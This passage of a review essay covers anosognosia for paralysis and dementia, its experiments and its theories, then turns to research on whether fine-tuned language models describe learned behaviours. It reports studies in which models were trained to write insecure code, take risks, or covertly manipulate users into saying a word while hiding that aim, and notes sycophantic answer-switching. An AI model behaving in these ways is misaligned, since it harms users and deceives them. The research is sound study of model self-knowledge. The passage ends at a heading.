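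Moro and colleagues conclude that these patients acknowledge the paralysis at some non-verbal level. Habit is another possible explanation, because the 12 patients had lived with one working arm for an average of 75 days, long enough to learn through practice that a tray tips when held by the end. *Implicit Selective Attention* (Esposito, Palermo and colleagues, 2023) reviews evidence that circuits deep in the brain learn from repeated experience which things matter and then steer attention towards them automatically. Much of that evidence comes from monkeys choosing where to look, so it makes the habit explanation plausible but doesn't show that it applies to grasping a saucepan.

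The timing of the tests also fits the idea that these patients had learned a habit. In the published patient data, the five implicitly aware patients were tested an average of 97 days after their strokes, and the other seven an average of 58. The two who never moved their hands inwards were tested at 22 and 33 days. The sample is small, there are exceptions (TD, one of the five, was tested at 43 days), and awareness might also return slowly for other reasons. Testing the same patients repeatedly from the first week would help distinguish a habit from hidden knowledge, because a habit should be missing at first and grow with practice, while hidden knowledge could appear on the first attempt.

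One patient, PS, seemed to have the opposite pattern. He scored only 1 out of 23 for unawareness in the interview, but said he would lift every object with two hands and usually took hold of the end. Moro and colleagues call this preserved verbal awareness without implicit awareness. Yet in the lifting task PS's words and actions agreed, and both were wrong. The mismatch was between his answers to general questions and his plans for a particular object. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* mentions a patient who eventually admitted a paralysis under questioning but did not appear to believe it, and PS may have been similar.

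### When trying changes the answer

In a second task, the same 12 patients judged how well they could do five two-handed actions, such as tying a knot or dealing cards, before, during and after trying. For each action, they scored 3 points if they recognised the problem as soon as they heard the instruction, 2 if they recognised it during the attempt, 1 if only after failing and 0 if never. Moro and colleagues use the term emergent awareness for an admission that appears only when the patient has to act. They found it in three patients, but their cut-off was the top quarter of the group's own scores, which would pick out about three of 12 patients whatever the scores were. The individual scores are more informative, with one patient, AG, scoring 14 out of 15 and another, SA, scoring 1.

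AG was also one of the two patients who grasped every object by its end. The other, NC, scored 9. Across the group, patients who adjusted their grip for the paralysis tended to be slower to admit it when they tried to act (r = −0.68). If implicit awareness were a weak form of ordinary awareness, not yet put into words, the correlation should have been positive. The result fits better with separate processes, one adjusting the grip and another revising what the patient says about the paralysis, although a correlation from 12 people could change a lot with a few more patients.

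In another experiment, the movements of patients' healthy hand matched their false belief that the paralysed one could move. When healthy people draw lines with one hand and circles with the other, the lines bulge towards ovals. Garbarini, Rabuffetti and colleagues (2012), in *'Moving' a paralysed hand*, gave this task to patients with anosognosia, who tried to draw circles with the paralysed left hand. According to a summary in Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou (2014), in *Restoring awareness*, when three such patients were blindfolded, the lines they drew with the right hand became more oval, as if the left hand were really moving. Their brains were evidently still planning movements for the left hand, and any hidden knowledge of the paralysis did not reach the system that plans them.

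### Words that slow patients down

In *Attention and emotion in anosognosia*, Nardone, Ward and colleagues (2007) showed patients words connected with paralysis during a test of attention and measured how quickly they responded. When the words were emotionally threatening, patients who knew of their paralysis responded faster, while those who denied it responded more slowly. The test involved no lifting, so a learned way of lifting trays cannot explain this effect. Nardone and colleagues take the slowing as a sign of implicit awareness and think the pattern resembles repression, in which a person keeps a painful thought out of consciousness.

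In a related experiment published in 2010, Fotopoulou and colleagues gave patients a task that required them to inhibit a response. The material concerned their disability, other unpleasant subjects or neutral ones. Six of the seven patients with anosognosia showed implicit awareness. Fotopoulou drew a strong conclusion in a King's College London announcement, describing motor failures as "selectively, purposefully, yet unconsciously forgotten".

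The slowing shows that words about paralysis had a special significance for these patients, but not that they believed themselves paralysed. By the time of such a test, doctors, nurses and relatives have usually asked about the arm many times and contradicted the answers. A person who sincerely believes that the arm works might well find the word "paralysed" upsetting after a week of that. Researchers could check this by including words for a disability that the patient does not have but has been asked about repeatedly. If those words slowed the patient equally, the questioning would be enough to explain the effect.

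Those who favour the stronger reading combine several kinds of evidence. *Anosognosia as motivated unawareness* argues that psychological defence is one of the causes, citing implicit awareness, fluctuations in awareness, and dramatic changes after psychotherapy or after someone presents the paralysis in a less threatening way. Fluctuation is hard to reconcile with the idea that the information has simply gone, since a patient who admits the paralysis on Monday and denies it on Tuesday must have had the information on Monday. But awareness could also fluctuate because patients forget, as some of Marcel and colleagues' patients did within minutes of a failed movement. Motive also cannot be the whole cause. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* notes that even Weinstein, who had championed the defence theory since the 1950s, later accepted that it could not explain why anosognosia mostly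 follows damage to the right hemisphere.

Marcel and colleagues found another possible sign of hidden knowledge in patients' explanations. When patients overestimated their ability at a two-handed task, the researchers asked how they would do it. Some described an ordinary two-handed method, as expected from someone unaware of any paralysis. Others gave bizarre explanations that implied some awareness of the problem. These answers are weak evidence by themselves, because brain damage can make reasoning strange, but someone who believed both hands worked would have no need to invent an unusual way to tie a knot.

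### The same arm from another point of view

Some of Marcel and colleagues' patients overestimated their own ability but answered realistically when asked how well the examiner would do in the same condition. This is better evidence that they knew of their paralysis than the position of a hand on a tray, because the question does not mention paralysis and the patient has to supply that information. The question does hint that the condition matters, but a patient who was only following the hint would probably lower the estimate for every task, even those that need only one hand, so the interview's one-handed tasks are a useful check.

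*Awareness is in the eye of the observer* (2022) reports a larger test of the same idea in 17 patients with anosognosia and 17 right-hemisphere stroke patients without it. Those with anosognosia were more aware of their own paralysis when asked about it from a third-person view than from a first-person one. The point of view made no significant difference to the comparison group. In a second experiment, both groups judged the abilities of another patient, played by a stooge. The patients with anosognosia did somewhat worse than the others, though not significantly, and changing the point of view did not help them.

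Moro and colleagues had found a clearer advantage for judging others. They asked their patients about ten activities, such as driving, dancing and lighting a gas cooker, and later asked the same questions about a paralysed patient sitting opposite in a wheelchair. One man, CF, wrongly claimed that he could do all ten but made no mistakes about the other patient. Two more made mistakes only about themselves, and a fourth nearly fit this pattern. Nobody made mistakes only about the other person. This may be partly because the other patient was easier to judge, since a wheelchair is a strong clue. Still, CF evidently understood what paralysis does to a person but did not know, or did not accept, that it applied to him.

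Besharati (2015), in *Cognitive, social and emotional processes in unawareness of illness following stroke*, describes studies of 53 patients in which anosognosia was associated with specific difficulties in working out what others see and think. Yet third-person questions improved awareness in patients with anosognosia. One possible explanation is that these patients seldom take another person's view by themselves but can do so when the question supplies it.

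Some of what patients say from an outside perspective comes from other people. Besharati and colleagues describe a patient, ED, who reached the correct conclusion that she had had a stroke by trusting what her doctors told her. She added, "I am not so sure, but the doctors are the experts".

### Watching oneself on video

The best-known attempt to use the outside view as a treatment is a single case that Fotopoulou, Rudd, Holmes and Kopelman published in 2009 and Besharati and colleagues later retold. LM, a 76-year-old woman, had no movement on her left side after a right-hemisphere stroke. She claimed that she could walk and clap, and described walking around the ward and washing and dressing herself, though she had done none of these things. Showing her the paralysed arm on the right side of her view, where neglect would not keep her from seeing it, made no difference.

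The researchers filmed LM answering questions about her paralysis and then played her a 90-second clip. She immediately said that she had not been very realistic and that watching the video had changed her mind. A month later she was still aware of the paralysis. Her scores on tests of memory and planning had not changed, but her depression rating had risen above average.

Fotopoulou and colleagues propose two explanations. The first is that the video let LM see herself from the outside, as another person would, and her ability to observe herself this way had survived the stroke. The second is that she watched the video afterwards, when she was not trying to move her arm, so she had no intention to move that could give her the false impression of having moved it. The video changed both her viewpoint and the timing, so we can't tell from this case which one mattered. A mirror would let her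 see herself from the outside while she was trying to move, and a recording filmed from her own eye level would let her see the attempt afterwards without the outside view.

Neither explanation requires LM to have known about the paralysis before she watched the clip; she may have learned of it from the clip. Supporters of the defence theory can reply that she already had the information, since she had seen the arm lying still and heard the doctors' questions. That is a fair objection to the idea that she was simply ignorant, but the timing explanation can answer it without assuming a defence, because she may have received the earlier evidence when an intention to move could override it.

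Studies of two more patients followed. Besharati (2014), in *Another perspective on anosognosia*, explains that these studies added more clips and, in every case, emotional support and time to build a relationship with the patient. *Metacognition and Perspective-Taking in Alzheimer’s Disease* puts the timing at 15 days after the stroke for one patient and 89 days for the other. The first patient watched videos of themselves over several sessions, which dealt with the arm and then the leg. The second had one session, with clips of themselves and of another paralysed person who was aware of their own paralysis. Both patients' awareness improved at once, but the improvement did not automatically extend to every area of daily life, and Besharati recommends video as one part of a wider programme.

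Three patients without a comparison group cannot show how often the method works. Anosognosia often fades by itself in the first weeks. That could explain why LM was still aware after a month, but it hardly explains why she changed her mind within minutes. The case at 89 days is stronger evidence, because rapid natural recovery is less likely by then. In the two later cases, the emotional support may also have contributed.

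A larger study in psychosis raises doubts about whether patients need to see themselves to gain insight. In 2012, David and colleagues showed 21 patients with schizophrenia a video of themselves during an acute episode, and 19 others a video of an actor portraying similar symptoms. Insight improved in both groups, with no clear difference between them. Either patients can learn about their own illness by watching another person's, or both groups were improving anyway.

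Reviewers are nonetheless fairly positive about video. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* found more promising and lasting effects from treatments that let patients observe themselves or compare an intended movement with the result. Several other treatments had brief or small effects. *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial* repeats that conclusion but relies on the same review, so it adds no independent support.

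### Admitting a loss without concern

Besharati and colleagues place anosodiaphoria, in which a patient admits a deficit but is unconcerned by it, at the mild end of a range that runs to blatant denial. A single range is misleading if knowledge of a deficit and concern about it can vary separately, as they seem to in the woman who told her doctors that she was not left-handed anyway. Other patients say they hate a limb, a reaction called misoplegia.

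Patients with anosognosia still feel emotions. In Moro and colleagues' study, their depression and anxiety scores did not differ significantly, on average, from those of patients who knew of their paralysis. The groups differed when examiners asked for memories of events that had caused fear, sadness or other emotions. Patients who knew of their paralysis tended to connect fear and sadness with their disabilities, while only one patient with anosognosia mentioned the illness, even after direct questions. This is to be expected from people who do not think they are paralysed, so it is not evidence of anosodiaphoria in the strict sense, which requires the patient to admit the deficit.

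The patient TD admitted that his arm and leg were paralysed, but none of his emotional memories concerned the paralysis. He also failed to see that it affected his daily life, and someone who expects to go on walking and dressing as before has little reason to worry. Apparent indifference may therefore come from partial knowledge. To find out, an examiner would have to ask such a patient what the paralysis will prevent. If a patient correctly predicts that she will need help to wash and dress but is still unconcerned, then the concern itself is missing.

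LM seems to have become concerned when she learned of her paralysis, since her depression rating rose after the video. Advocates of the defence theory can treat this as pain that her denial had been holding back, but it could equally be an ordinary reaction to bad news. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* cites research in which patients who behaved as if in denial soon after a stroke felt less fear at the time and more often became depressed later. This denial looks like a defence that works temporarily, but it was independent of anosognosia, so a patient's calm is poor evidence about whether she knows that her arm is paralysed.

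## Brain lesion studies and theories of why awareness fails

Finding out that an arm is paralysed takes several steps. Signals from the arm have to reach the brain, the brain has to register that they don't fit the intended movement, and the patient has to accept that the arm is paralysed and remember it. Most theories of anosognosia place the failure at one or more of these steps. According to the theory of motivated denial, the patient instead receives this information but cannot bear it.

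### Motivated denial

In the 1950s Weinstein and Kahn argued that everyone has a motive to deny illness, and that anosognosia is an unconscious defence against the distress of a catastrophe like paralysis. McGlynn and Schacter (1989), in *Unawareness of deficits in neuropsychological syndromes*, describe a patient in this kind of denial as aware of the deficit in some sense but unwilling to confront it.

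To test the idea, Weinstein and Kahn asked relatives and close associates what each patient had been like before the stroke. According to Formica and colleagues, the patients with anosognosia had more often coped with problems by denying them. But the relatives and associates knew how the patient had behaved since the stroke, which may have biased their memories. Vocat, Staub and colleagues, in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia*, cite three later studies that found no distinctive personality traits. They also found no significant link between anosognosia and optimism (r = 0.13) or mood in their own patients.

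Nerve damage outside the brain can paralyse a limb as completely as brain damage can, and it should give patients an equally strong motive to deny the paralysis, yet it almost never causes anosognosia. Putting cold water in the ear, which stimulates the balance system, can make anosognosia disappear briefly, and it is hard to see why that would remove a motive to deny.

In *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Besharati, Forkel and colleagues (2014) induced positive and negative emotions in 11 patients with anosognosia and 10 stroke patients without it. Negative emotion improved the first group's awareness of their paralysis, while positive emotion did not. A simple defence theory, in which anosognosia protects patients from distress, predicts the opposite, that upsetting them would strengthen it.

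### Missing feedback from the limb

Babinski suspected that patients don't notice their paralysis because they cannot feel the limb. Receptors in the muscles and joints normally supply proprioception, the sense of where the body is and how it is moving. If a stroke cuts off these signals, the patient doesn't feel that the arm has stayed still, and neglect may keep them from seeing that it has. Levine added in 1990 that people do not perceive a loss of sensation directly. They have to infer it by observing themselves, which a confused patient may never do.

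The best evidence comes from Vocat and colleagues, who slightly moved each patient's finger, wrist and elbow and asked which way each had moved. In the first three days after the stroke, patients who did badly on this test tended to have more severe anosognosia (r = 0.62). When the researchers analysed many deficits together, proprioceptive loss was the only significant predictor.

Yet eight patients with the worst possible proprioception score mentioned their paralysis at the first general question, and one patient with anosognosia felt most of the movements correctly. Vocat and colleagues also cite a study in which most patients with anosognosia and neglect still denied their weakness when they saw the arm on their right, where neglect should not hide it. Missing feedback can explain why patients don't discover a paralysis on their own, but not why they still deny it when shown.

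### Comparing the intended movement with the actual one

Jenkinson and Fotopoulou, in *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, explain a group of theories based on a model of how the brain controls movement. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it keeps a copy. A predictor uses the copy to work out what the movement should feel like, and a comparator checks this prediction against the feedback. A mismatch produces an error signal, which can correct the person's impression of having moved. Awareness of moving depends mainly on the prediction, so without an error signal people experience the movement they intended.

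Heilman, Frith and colleagues, and Berti and colleagues each proposed a different fault in this system.

| Theory | Intention to move | Comparator | Why there is no error signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilman | Missing | Working | Without an intention there is no prediction, so stillness matches what the brain expects |
| Frith and colleagues | Intact | Lacks the feedback it needs | The feedback is absent, or the patient neglects it |
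| Berti and colleagues | Intact | Damaged | The brain does not compare the prediction with the feedback |

Muscle recordings can test whether a patient intends to move. When healthy people move either arm, the chest muscles on both sides contract. Gold, Heilman and colleagues (1994) asked a man with anosognosia to squeeze a device with his weak hand, and neither chest muscle contracted, as if he had formed no intention to move. But according to the clinical description, he could squeeze the device with that hand, so he was not completely paralysed, and Berti and colleagues questioned the diagnosis. In 2007 they asked another patient with anosognosia to reach with the paralysed left arm. The left trapezius, a muscle at the back of the neck, became active, so this patient was evidently trying to move.

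The patients who drew ovals while trying to move a paralysed hand also seem to have had intact intentions. Another problem for Heilman's theory is that some patients feel they have just moved the arm. It isn't clear where that feeling would come from if they never intended to move. The theory may still be right about some patients.

In *Shared cortical anatomy for motor awareness and motor control*, Berti, Bottini and colleagues (2005) studied patients who insisted that they could move a paralysed limb. They linked this denial to lesions in areas that program movements, particularly the premotor cortex. Based mainly on the location of the damage, they suggest that the brain may monitor a function with the same network that carries it out. If so, the damage that removes an ability can also remove the means of noticing the loss.

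Fornia, Puglisi and colleagues (2020), in *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness*, deliberately produced a similar failure of awareness for a few seconds at a time. Their 12 patients were awake during surgery for tumours in the left hemisphere. Each kept manipulating a handle with the right hand while the surgeons passed a weak current into one spot on the brain's surface. Eight patients had to say "OK" while the hand was working and "stop" when it had trouble. They still said "OK" in eight of nine trials when stimulation of the premotor cortex halted the hand, but correctly said "stop" in all ten trials when stimulation of the sensory cortex halted it. The other four patients answered a question just after premotor stimulation, and in all four trials they wrongly reported that the hand had kept working.

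The surgeons induced the fault themselves, so this is stronger evidence of cause than a lesion study can give. Interfering with the hand's sensory area did not make patients unaware of the failure, which is evidence against missing feedback as a full explanation. However, the numbers are small, and the delayed question came only after premotor stimulation, so those four answers could reflect a tendency to say yes.

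The comparator theories explain awareness of a single movement better than they explain a lasting belief. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou describe NS, a 27-year-old man who still had anosognosia more than a year after a severe head injury. When asked to lift his paralysed arm and leg, he strained, seemed surprised, and said "oh, dear me, it's not moving". He noticed the mismatch, but his awareness did not last.

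### Modules cut off from awareness

McGlynn and Schacter proposed that separate brain modules handle functions such as movement and vision and pass information to an awareness system in the parietal lobes. In their model, an executive system in the frontal lobes handles more complex abilities, such as memory and problem-solving. If damage cuts the link between one module and these systems, information about that module's failure does not reach awareness, but other information still does.

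This fits patients whose unawareness is specific to one deficit. McGlynn and Schacter mention a 76-year-old woman from a 1937 report who knew about her severe memory problems and her paralysed left arm but denied that her left leg was paralysed. The theory also predicts that parietal damage will make patients unaware of problems with movement and perception, while frontal damage will make them unaware of problems with memory and reasoning.

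Vocat and colleagues object that many patients actively resist the diagnosis, as in a 1923 case report of a man who showed "a real obstinacy to not admit it". A patient can still hear the diagnosis from a doctor because the damage has not affected hearing, so a broken link from the movement module cannot be the whole explanation.

Geschwind proposed an older version of the theory in 1965, in which the broken link is between the two halves of the brain. The left half, which usually controls speech, loses contact with the damaged right half and makes up explanations for what has happened. This would account for the strange excuses some patients give, but Jenkinson and Fotopoulou conclude that it failed direct tests.

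### Two faults at once

Davies, Davies and Coltheart argued in 2005 that anosognosia needs two faults, an abnormal experience and a failure to reject the belief it suggests. For example, a patient may try to raise her arm and feel that it has gone up. Most people would look at the arm and realise that it hadn't moved, but a patient who also has trouble evaluating beliefs goes on believing that it did. This explains why patients can resist evidence about the arm and still be sensible about other things, because the second fault does harm only where a misleading experience has suggested a false belief. It could also explain why the eight patients who had completely lost proprioception still knew they were paralysed, if their ability to check beliefs was intact.

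Vocat and colleagues found that the effects of deficits add up. They classed a deficit as severe if it was worse than the group's median, and counted how many patients had some degree of anosognosia in the first three days.

| Severe deficits | Patients with some anosognosia |
|---|---|
| Both neglect and loss of proprioception | 14 of 18 (78%) |
| Only one of them | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Neither | 2 of 14 (14%) |

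These figures support the idea that causes combine, but they are a poor test of the two-factor theory, because neglect and loss of proprioception both distort what the patient experiences and neither is a failure to evaluate beliefs. Half of the patients with only one of the two had some anosognosia, so anosognosia did not require both.

The main difficulty is finding the second fault. Vocat and colleagues' tests of mental flexibility and verbal fluency showed no relation to anosognosia. Perhaps the tests measured the wrong ability. But until researchers can measure the second fault separately, they can only infer it from the belief it is supposed to explain.

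### The petrified self

The Cognitive Awareness Model, which Agnew and Morris proposed, adds long-term memory to the comparator idea. Sigala, Cobandag and colleagues (2026), in *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury*, list its four parts:

- a personal database, which holds what people know about their own abilities
- incoming information about how they are doing now
- a comparator, which detects a difference between the two
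- an updating process, which revises the database

A woman with dementia who has always been good with money might pay the same bill twice. If her comparator has failed, she doesn't notice the mistake. In the model, this is executive anosognosia. If only the updating of her self-knowledge has failed, she notices and is annoyed, but the next day she tells her daughter that she never makes mistakes with bills. This is mnemonic anosognosia. The model also includes primary anosognosia, in which broken connections disrupt the flow of information into awareness or the control over it.

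Mograbi, Brown and Morris introduced the term "petrified self" in 2009 for the outdated self-knowledge that results when updating fails in Alzheimer's disease. The disease damages the hippocampus, which the brain needs to store new memories, so the patient forms no lasting memory of recent errors. Older self-knowledge survives much longer, particularly general facts that the person has recalled many times. When asked about her abilities, the patient answers from that older knowledge and describes herself as she was before the illness.

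*The Petrified Self 10 Years After* (Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi, 2020) describes the most direct evidence, a study in which patients with Alzheimer's disease estimated their performance more accurately after a memory test than before it. An hour later, their estimates were as poor as they had been before the test. In another study, patients' memory and their judgement of it both improved after memory training, but they still overestimated how well they would do.

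The theory does not fit every patient. Lenzoni and colleagues report that some patients also misjudge individual answers as they give them, which suggests a fault in monitoring as well as in storage. *Trajectories of Self-Awareness Across the Alzheimer's Disease Spectrum* lists a 2018 study of 30 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 35 healthy people in which anosognosia was unrelated to scores on memory and other tests. If forgetting were the whole cause, patients with worse memories should also have been less aware. Anosognosia was instead associated with shrinkage in the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal area involved in detecting errors. A 2017 study on the same list, which included 35 people with mild memory impairment, linked anosognosia to reduced activity in the hippocampus and posterior cingulate.

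Sigala and colleagues note that the evidence for extending the petrified self beyond Alzheimer's disease is thin, consisting of one study of frontotemporal dementia and one case description of brain injury. They also cite a review of traumatic brain injury in which poor self-awareness was associated with poor executive function, such as planning and self-control, in 12 of 15 studies. The Cognitive Awareness Model can explain the other three by assuming those patients had a memory fault instead. This makes the model hard to refute unless researchers measure noticing and storing separately, as they did in the study with the one-hour delay.

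Mograbi and colleagues have since restated the theory in terms of prediction errors. The brain gives each error a weight, called its precision, which plays the same role as k in the updating formula. Sigala and colleagues object that nobody has worked out which brain circuits set the weight, so it is hard to predict which lesions would make it too low.

### Mapping the damage

Lesion mapping compares patients who have anosognosia with those who do not, to find where brain damage is associated with unawareness. In early studies, Berti and colleagues linked anosognosia to damage in the premotor cortex, while Karnath and colleagues linked it to damage in the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. Differences in how soon after the stroke patients were assessed may partly explain the conflicting results. In Vocat and colleagues' patients, anosognosia in the first three days was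 associated mainly with damage to the front of the insula and nearby deep structures. A week after the stroke, it was also associated with damage to the premotor cortex, the cingulate, the junction of the parietal and temporal lobes, the hippocampus and the amygdala.

In *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019) compared 95 patients with anosognosia and 79 without. All 174 had a paralysed left arm after a right-hemisphere stroke. Two researchers who didn't know which group each patient was in drew the lesion from each scan. Software then estimated which white-matter tracts (bundles of fibres that connect distant brain regions) the lesion had probably cut. The comparison between the groups took account of age, lesion size, time since the stroke, neglect and memory span.

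Anosognosia went with disconnection in three systems:

- the premotor loop, which helps to monitor movement
- part of the limbic system, which supports memory, emotion and thinking about oneself
- the ventral attention network, which picks out what is important

Pacella and colleagues then tested how much each kind of damage improved a model that contained only the patients' other characteristics. They used Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one model than under another. Adding damage to any one of four tracts gave a factor between 180 and 571, while adding damage to a single region, such as the insula, gave a factor between 1.2 and 3.2. The best model combined the tracts and the regions. No single system could fully explain anosognosia, which is a problem for any theory that attributes it to one fault.

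The maps are less informative about what each system contributes. Pacella and colleagues took the roles of the three systems from other research and classified patients with the Bisiach interview alone. They did not check, for example, whether patients with limbic damage were especially bad at updating beliefs about themselves.

Kletenik and colleagues (2023), in *Network Localization of Awareness in Visual and Motor Anosognosia*, looked for something common to different kinds of unawareness. They collected 267 lesions that had caused vision loss or weakness, in patients who were aware of their deficit and patients who were not. They used brain scans of 1,000 healthy people to find the regions whose activity normally varies with that of each lesion site. Unawareness of blindness and unawareness of weakness each had its own network, but both also involved connections to the hippocampus and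 the precuneus, an area on the inner surface of the parietal lobe.

Both structures are involved in memory. In Medical Xpress' *Study identifies brain network connections associated with anosognosia* (2023), Kletenik said that recognising a deficit requires the brain to compare what it sees now with what it has stored, and to update its record of what it can do. This explanation resembles the Cognitive Awareness Model, and would extend the role of memory from dementia to stroke. It is still an interpretation, because a lesion's connections to the hippocampus do not show that the patient failed to store anything.

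Pini, Bisio and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence of Visual and Motor Awareness in Human Parietal Cortex*, also found a part specific to each deficit and a part common to both. But in their map, the common part was disconnection between frontal and parietal regions that control movement and attention and combine information from the senses. Both teams inferred the patients' disconnections from the connections in healthy people's brains. Scanning the patients' own connections and testing their memory for recent failures would help decide between the two maps.

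### Who stays unaware, and for how long

Anosognosia is more common after damage to the right hemisphere, but interviews miss many patients with left-hemisphere damage because of language problems. Some evidence comes from patients whose paralysis was not caused by a stroke. Doctors briefly anaesthetise one half of the brain before some operations, and Vocat and colleagues note that patients are more often unaware of the resulting paralysis when it is the right half. Unawareness can also follow disruption of the left hemisphere. All of Fornia and colleagues' patients received the stimulation on the left, and Formica and colleagues describe a 53-year-old woman with a left-hemisphere stroke and no aphasia who scored 18 on the VATA-m, well above their cut-off of 6.2.

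Lesion size and other deficits matter more once the first days have passed. In Vocat and colleagues' study, the correlation between lesion size and anosognosia rose from a non-significant 0.30 after three days to 0.57 after a week. The best predictors also changed, from loss of proprioception to neglect and disorientation (such as not knowing the date or place). Memory for three words was significantly related to awareness only from the first week on. One explanation is that almost any patient can miss a paralysis at first if the arm sends no signals, but those still unaware a week later also have trouble inferring that they are paralysed or remembering it.

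The effect of trying a task fits this explanation. In the first three days, 69% of patients overestimated how well they could do tasks involving the paralysed arm. The figure fell to 54% just after they tried the tasks and to 47% 15 minutes later. At one week, the figures were 52% before trying, 53% just after and 55% 15 minutes later, so the patients who still overestimated themselves seemed to learn almost nothing from failing.

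Anosognosia fell from 32% of patients at three days to 5% at six months, but Vocat and colleagues examined 50 patients at the first stage, 44 at the second and only 19 at the last, so the 5% is one person. If unaware patients were more likely to drop out, the true six-month figure would be higher. Some patients, including five of the last 19, had also regained strength and so had less weakness to be unaware of. Unawareness may be most common in the first minutes after symptoms begin. Only 35% of patients could later describe the onset adequately, though confusion or poor memory could also explain that.

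Patients whose proprioception, vision, neglect or orientation improved more during the first week also tended to gain more awareness, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.44. These correlations are consistent with the deficits helping to keep patients unaware, but general recovery of the brain could also explain them.

### When each theory predicts that a change will be missed

Each of the theories can be restated for any system that acts and describes its own actions, because none of them depends on the change being a paralysis.

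| Theory | The system will miss a change when | An accurate report should return if someone |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated denial | Admitting the change has a cost | Removes the cost, without adding evidence |
| Missing feedback | The results of its actions do not reach it | Supplies the results by another route |
| Comparator | It reports what it intended, without checking the result | Has it judge a record of the action afterwards |
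| Disconnection | The part that registers the change has no link to the part that reports | Restores the link or provides a new one |
| Two-factor | Misleading evidence suggests a false belief and a separate fault prevents it from being rejected | Repairs either fault |
| Cognitive Awareness Model | It does not detect its errors, or detects them but does not store them | Points out the errors and makes sure that the correction is stored |

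Comparing a system's self-estimates immediately after its errors and again after a delay can show whether it fails to notice the errors or fails to store them. A system that cannot detect its errors will give a wrong estimate immediately. One that detects but does not store them will give a better estimate at first and then return to the old one.

Improvements provide another test. A system that denies painful facts has no reason to hide an improvement. But if its self-knowledge has stopped updating, it should miss improvements too and keep reporting a weakness it no longer has.

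## Experiments in which fine-tuned models described their new behaviour

Researchers can test whether a language model's self-description follows changes in its behaviour by training it to behave badly, training it back again and asking it about itself at every stage. In several experiments, a model's description of itself changed with its behaviour, although none of the training examples described that behaviour. It is less clear that the model was monitoring itself, because a change in its general character could have altered both what it did and what it said about itself.

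### Describing a habit learned from examples

*Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley et al., January 2025) introduced the idea of behavioural self-awareness, a model's ability to describe a behaviour it learned from examples, without training on such descriptions. In one setting, the training examples posed choices, such as between a 50% chance of a large reward and a smaller reward for certain, and gave the risky option as the answer. In another, the answers to programming tasks contained security flaws. A third used Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get someone to say a particular word, such as "ring", without saying it first or revealing this aim.

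In *Tell me about yourself: LLMs are aware of their learned behaviors*, researchers fine-tuned models and then asked them about themselves. A model trained on insecure code could answer, "The code I write is insecure."

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the three settings with open models. They asked the models, for example, whether they prefer risk or safety, whether they write secure or insecure code, and which of ten listed words they want the user to say. They also compared large LoRA adapters in every layer with a single-layer adapter of the smallest possible size, in which B has one column and A has one row.

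| Behaviour learned | Self-aware answers, large adapters in all layers | Self-aware answers, smallest adapter in one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 82% | 85% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | 72% | 66% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | 68% | 56% |

The last column gives the result for the layer that worked best, so it looks slightly better than the result for a typical layer would. Still, a tiny change to the weights was enough to alter both the behaviour and the description.

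Bozoukov and colleagues then replaced the adapter with a single vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to the original model's activations. The best vectors gave rates of 100%, 87%, 66% and 61%. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a similar result, in which models sometimes kept the ability when researchers trained only such a vector.

Such a vector is the same for every question, so it can't hold a record of past choices for the model to consult. It may just push every answer towards risk. The model would then choose the gamble, and also reply "risk" when asked for its preference, without examining its own choices. One could test this by also asking the model about other people's preferences, since a general push towards risk would make it describe them as risk-seeking too.

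Each vector was specific to one behaviour. When Bozoukov and colleagues added a vector from the insecure-code setting and asked about risk, only 10% or 11% of answers counted as self-aware. When they added a vector from the risk setting and asked about code, 18% to 22% did. They found no sign of a general mechanism that makes a model describe itself, or admit faults, regardless of what it has learned.

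### Predictions that followed a change

Before Betley and colleagues asked about broad habits, Binder, Chua and colleagues asked models to predict particular answers in *Looking Inward* (2024). For instance, a prompt might ask for the next country after France, Japan and Portugal. In a separate conversation, they gave the model the same prompt and asked what the second letter of its answer would be. They asked for a property of the answer because a model asked for the answer itself could have just responded to the prompt. They also didn't let the model write out any reasoning.

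At first the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. On kinds of task not in the training, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

That improvement could have come from learning general facts about GPT-4o, so the researchers trained a different model, Llama 3.1 70B, on the same examples. It predicted GPT-4o's behaviour with only 36.6% accuracy. When they swapped the roles, Llama predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8% despite being the more capable model. Extra training examples did not close the gap, which is evidence of privileged access.

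Binder and colleagues then took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and trained it on 1,000 answers written by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training data contained no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour, but the training changed its answers to other prompts. On prompts where the answers had changed, the model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A self-model that had not updated would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new. At least 42.9% of predictions matched neither version, so the self-model only partly tracked the change. GPT-4 gave similar results and the older GPT-3.5 weaker ones.

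Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. To predict the second letter of its answer, it begins to work out the answer internally and then reads off the letter. In such a model, the same weights produce both the behaviour and the prediction, so there is no stored self-description to go out of date.

Self-simulation would also explain where the method failed. The models could not beat the simple guess when asked about the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a main character in their story or the length of a response. To answer, they would have to compute a long text internally, which they probably cannot do in a single forward pass.

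One of the failures concerned the invented model A's habit of giving in when a user objects. Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict whether it would switch its answer when asked "Are you sure?". Llama reached 74.5% accuracy, well above the 50% expected from guessing, but GPT-4o reached 76.5% after training on the same facts about Llama, so Llama had no advantage in predicting itself. Models had privileged access only to their short, simple answers, and only after training on thousands of examples to predict themselves.

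### Models made harmful and then repaired

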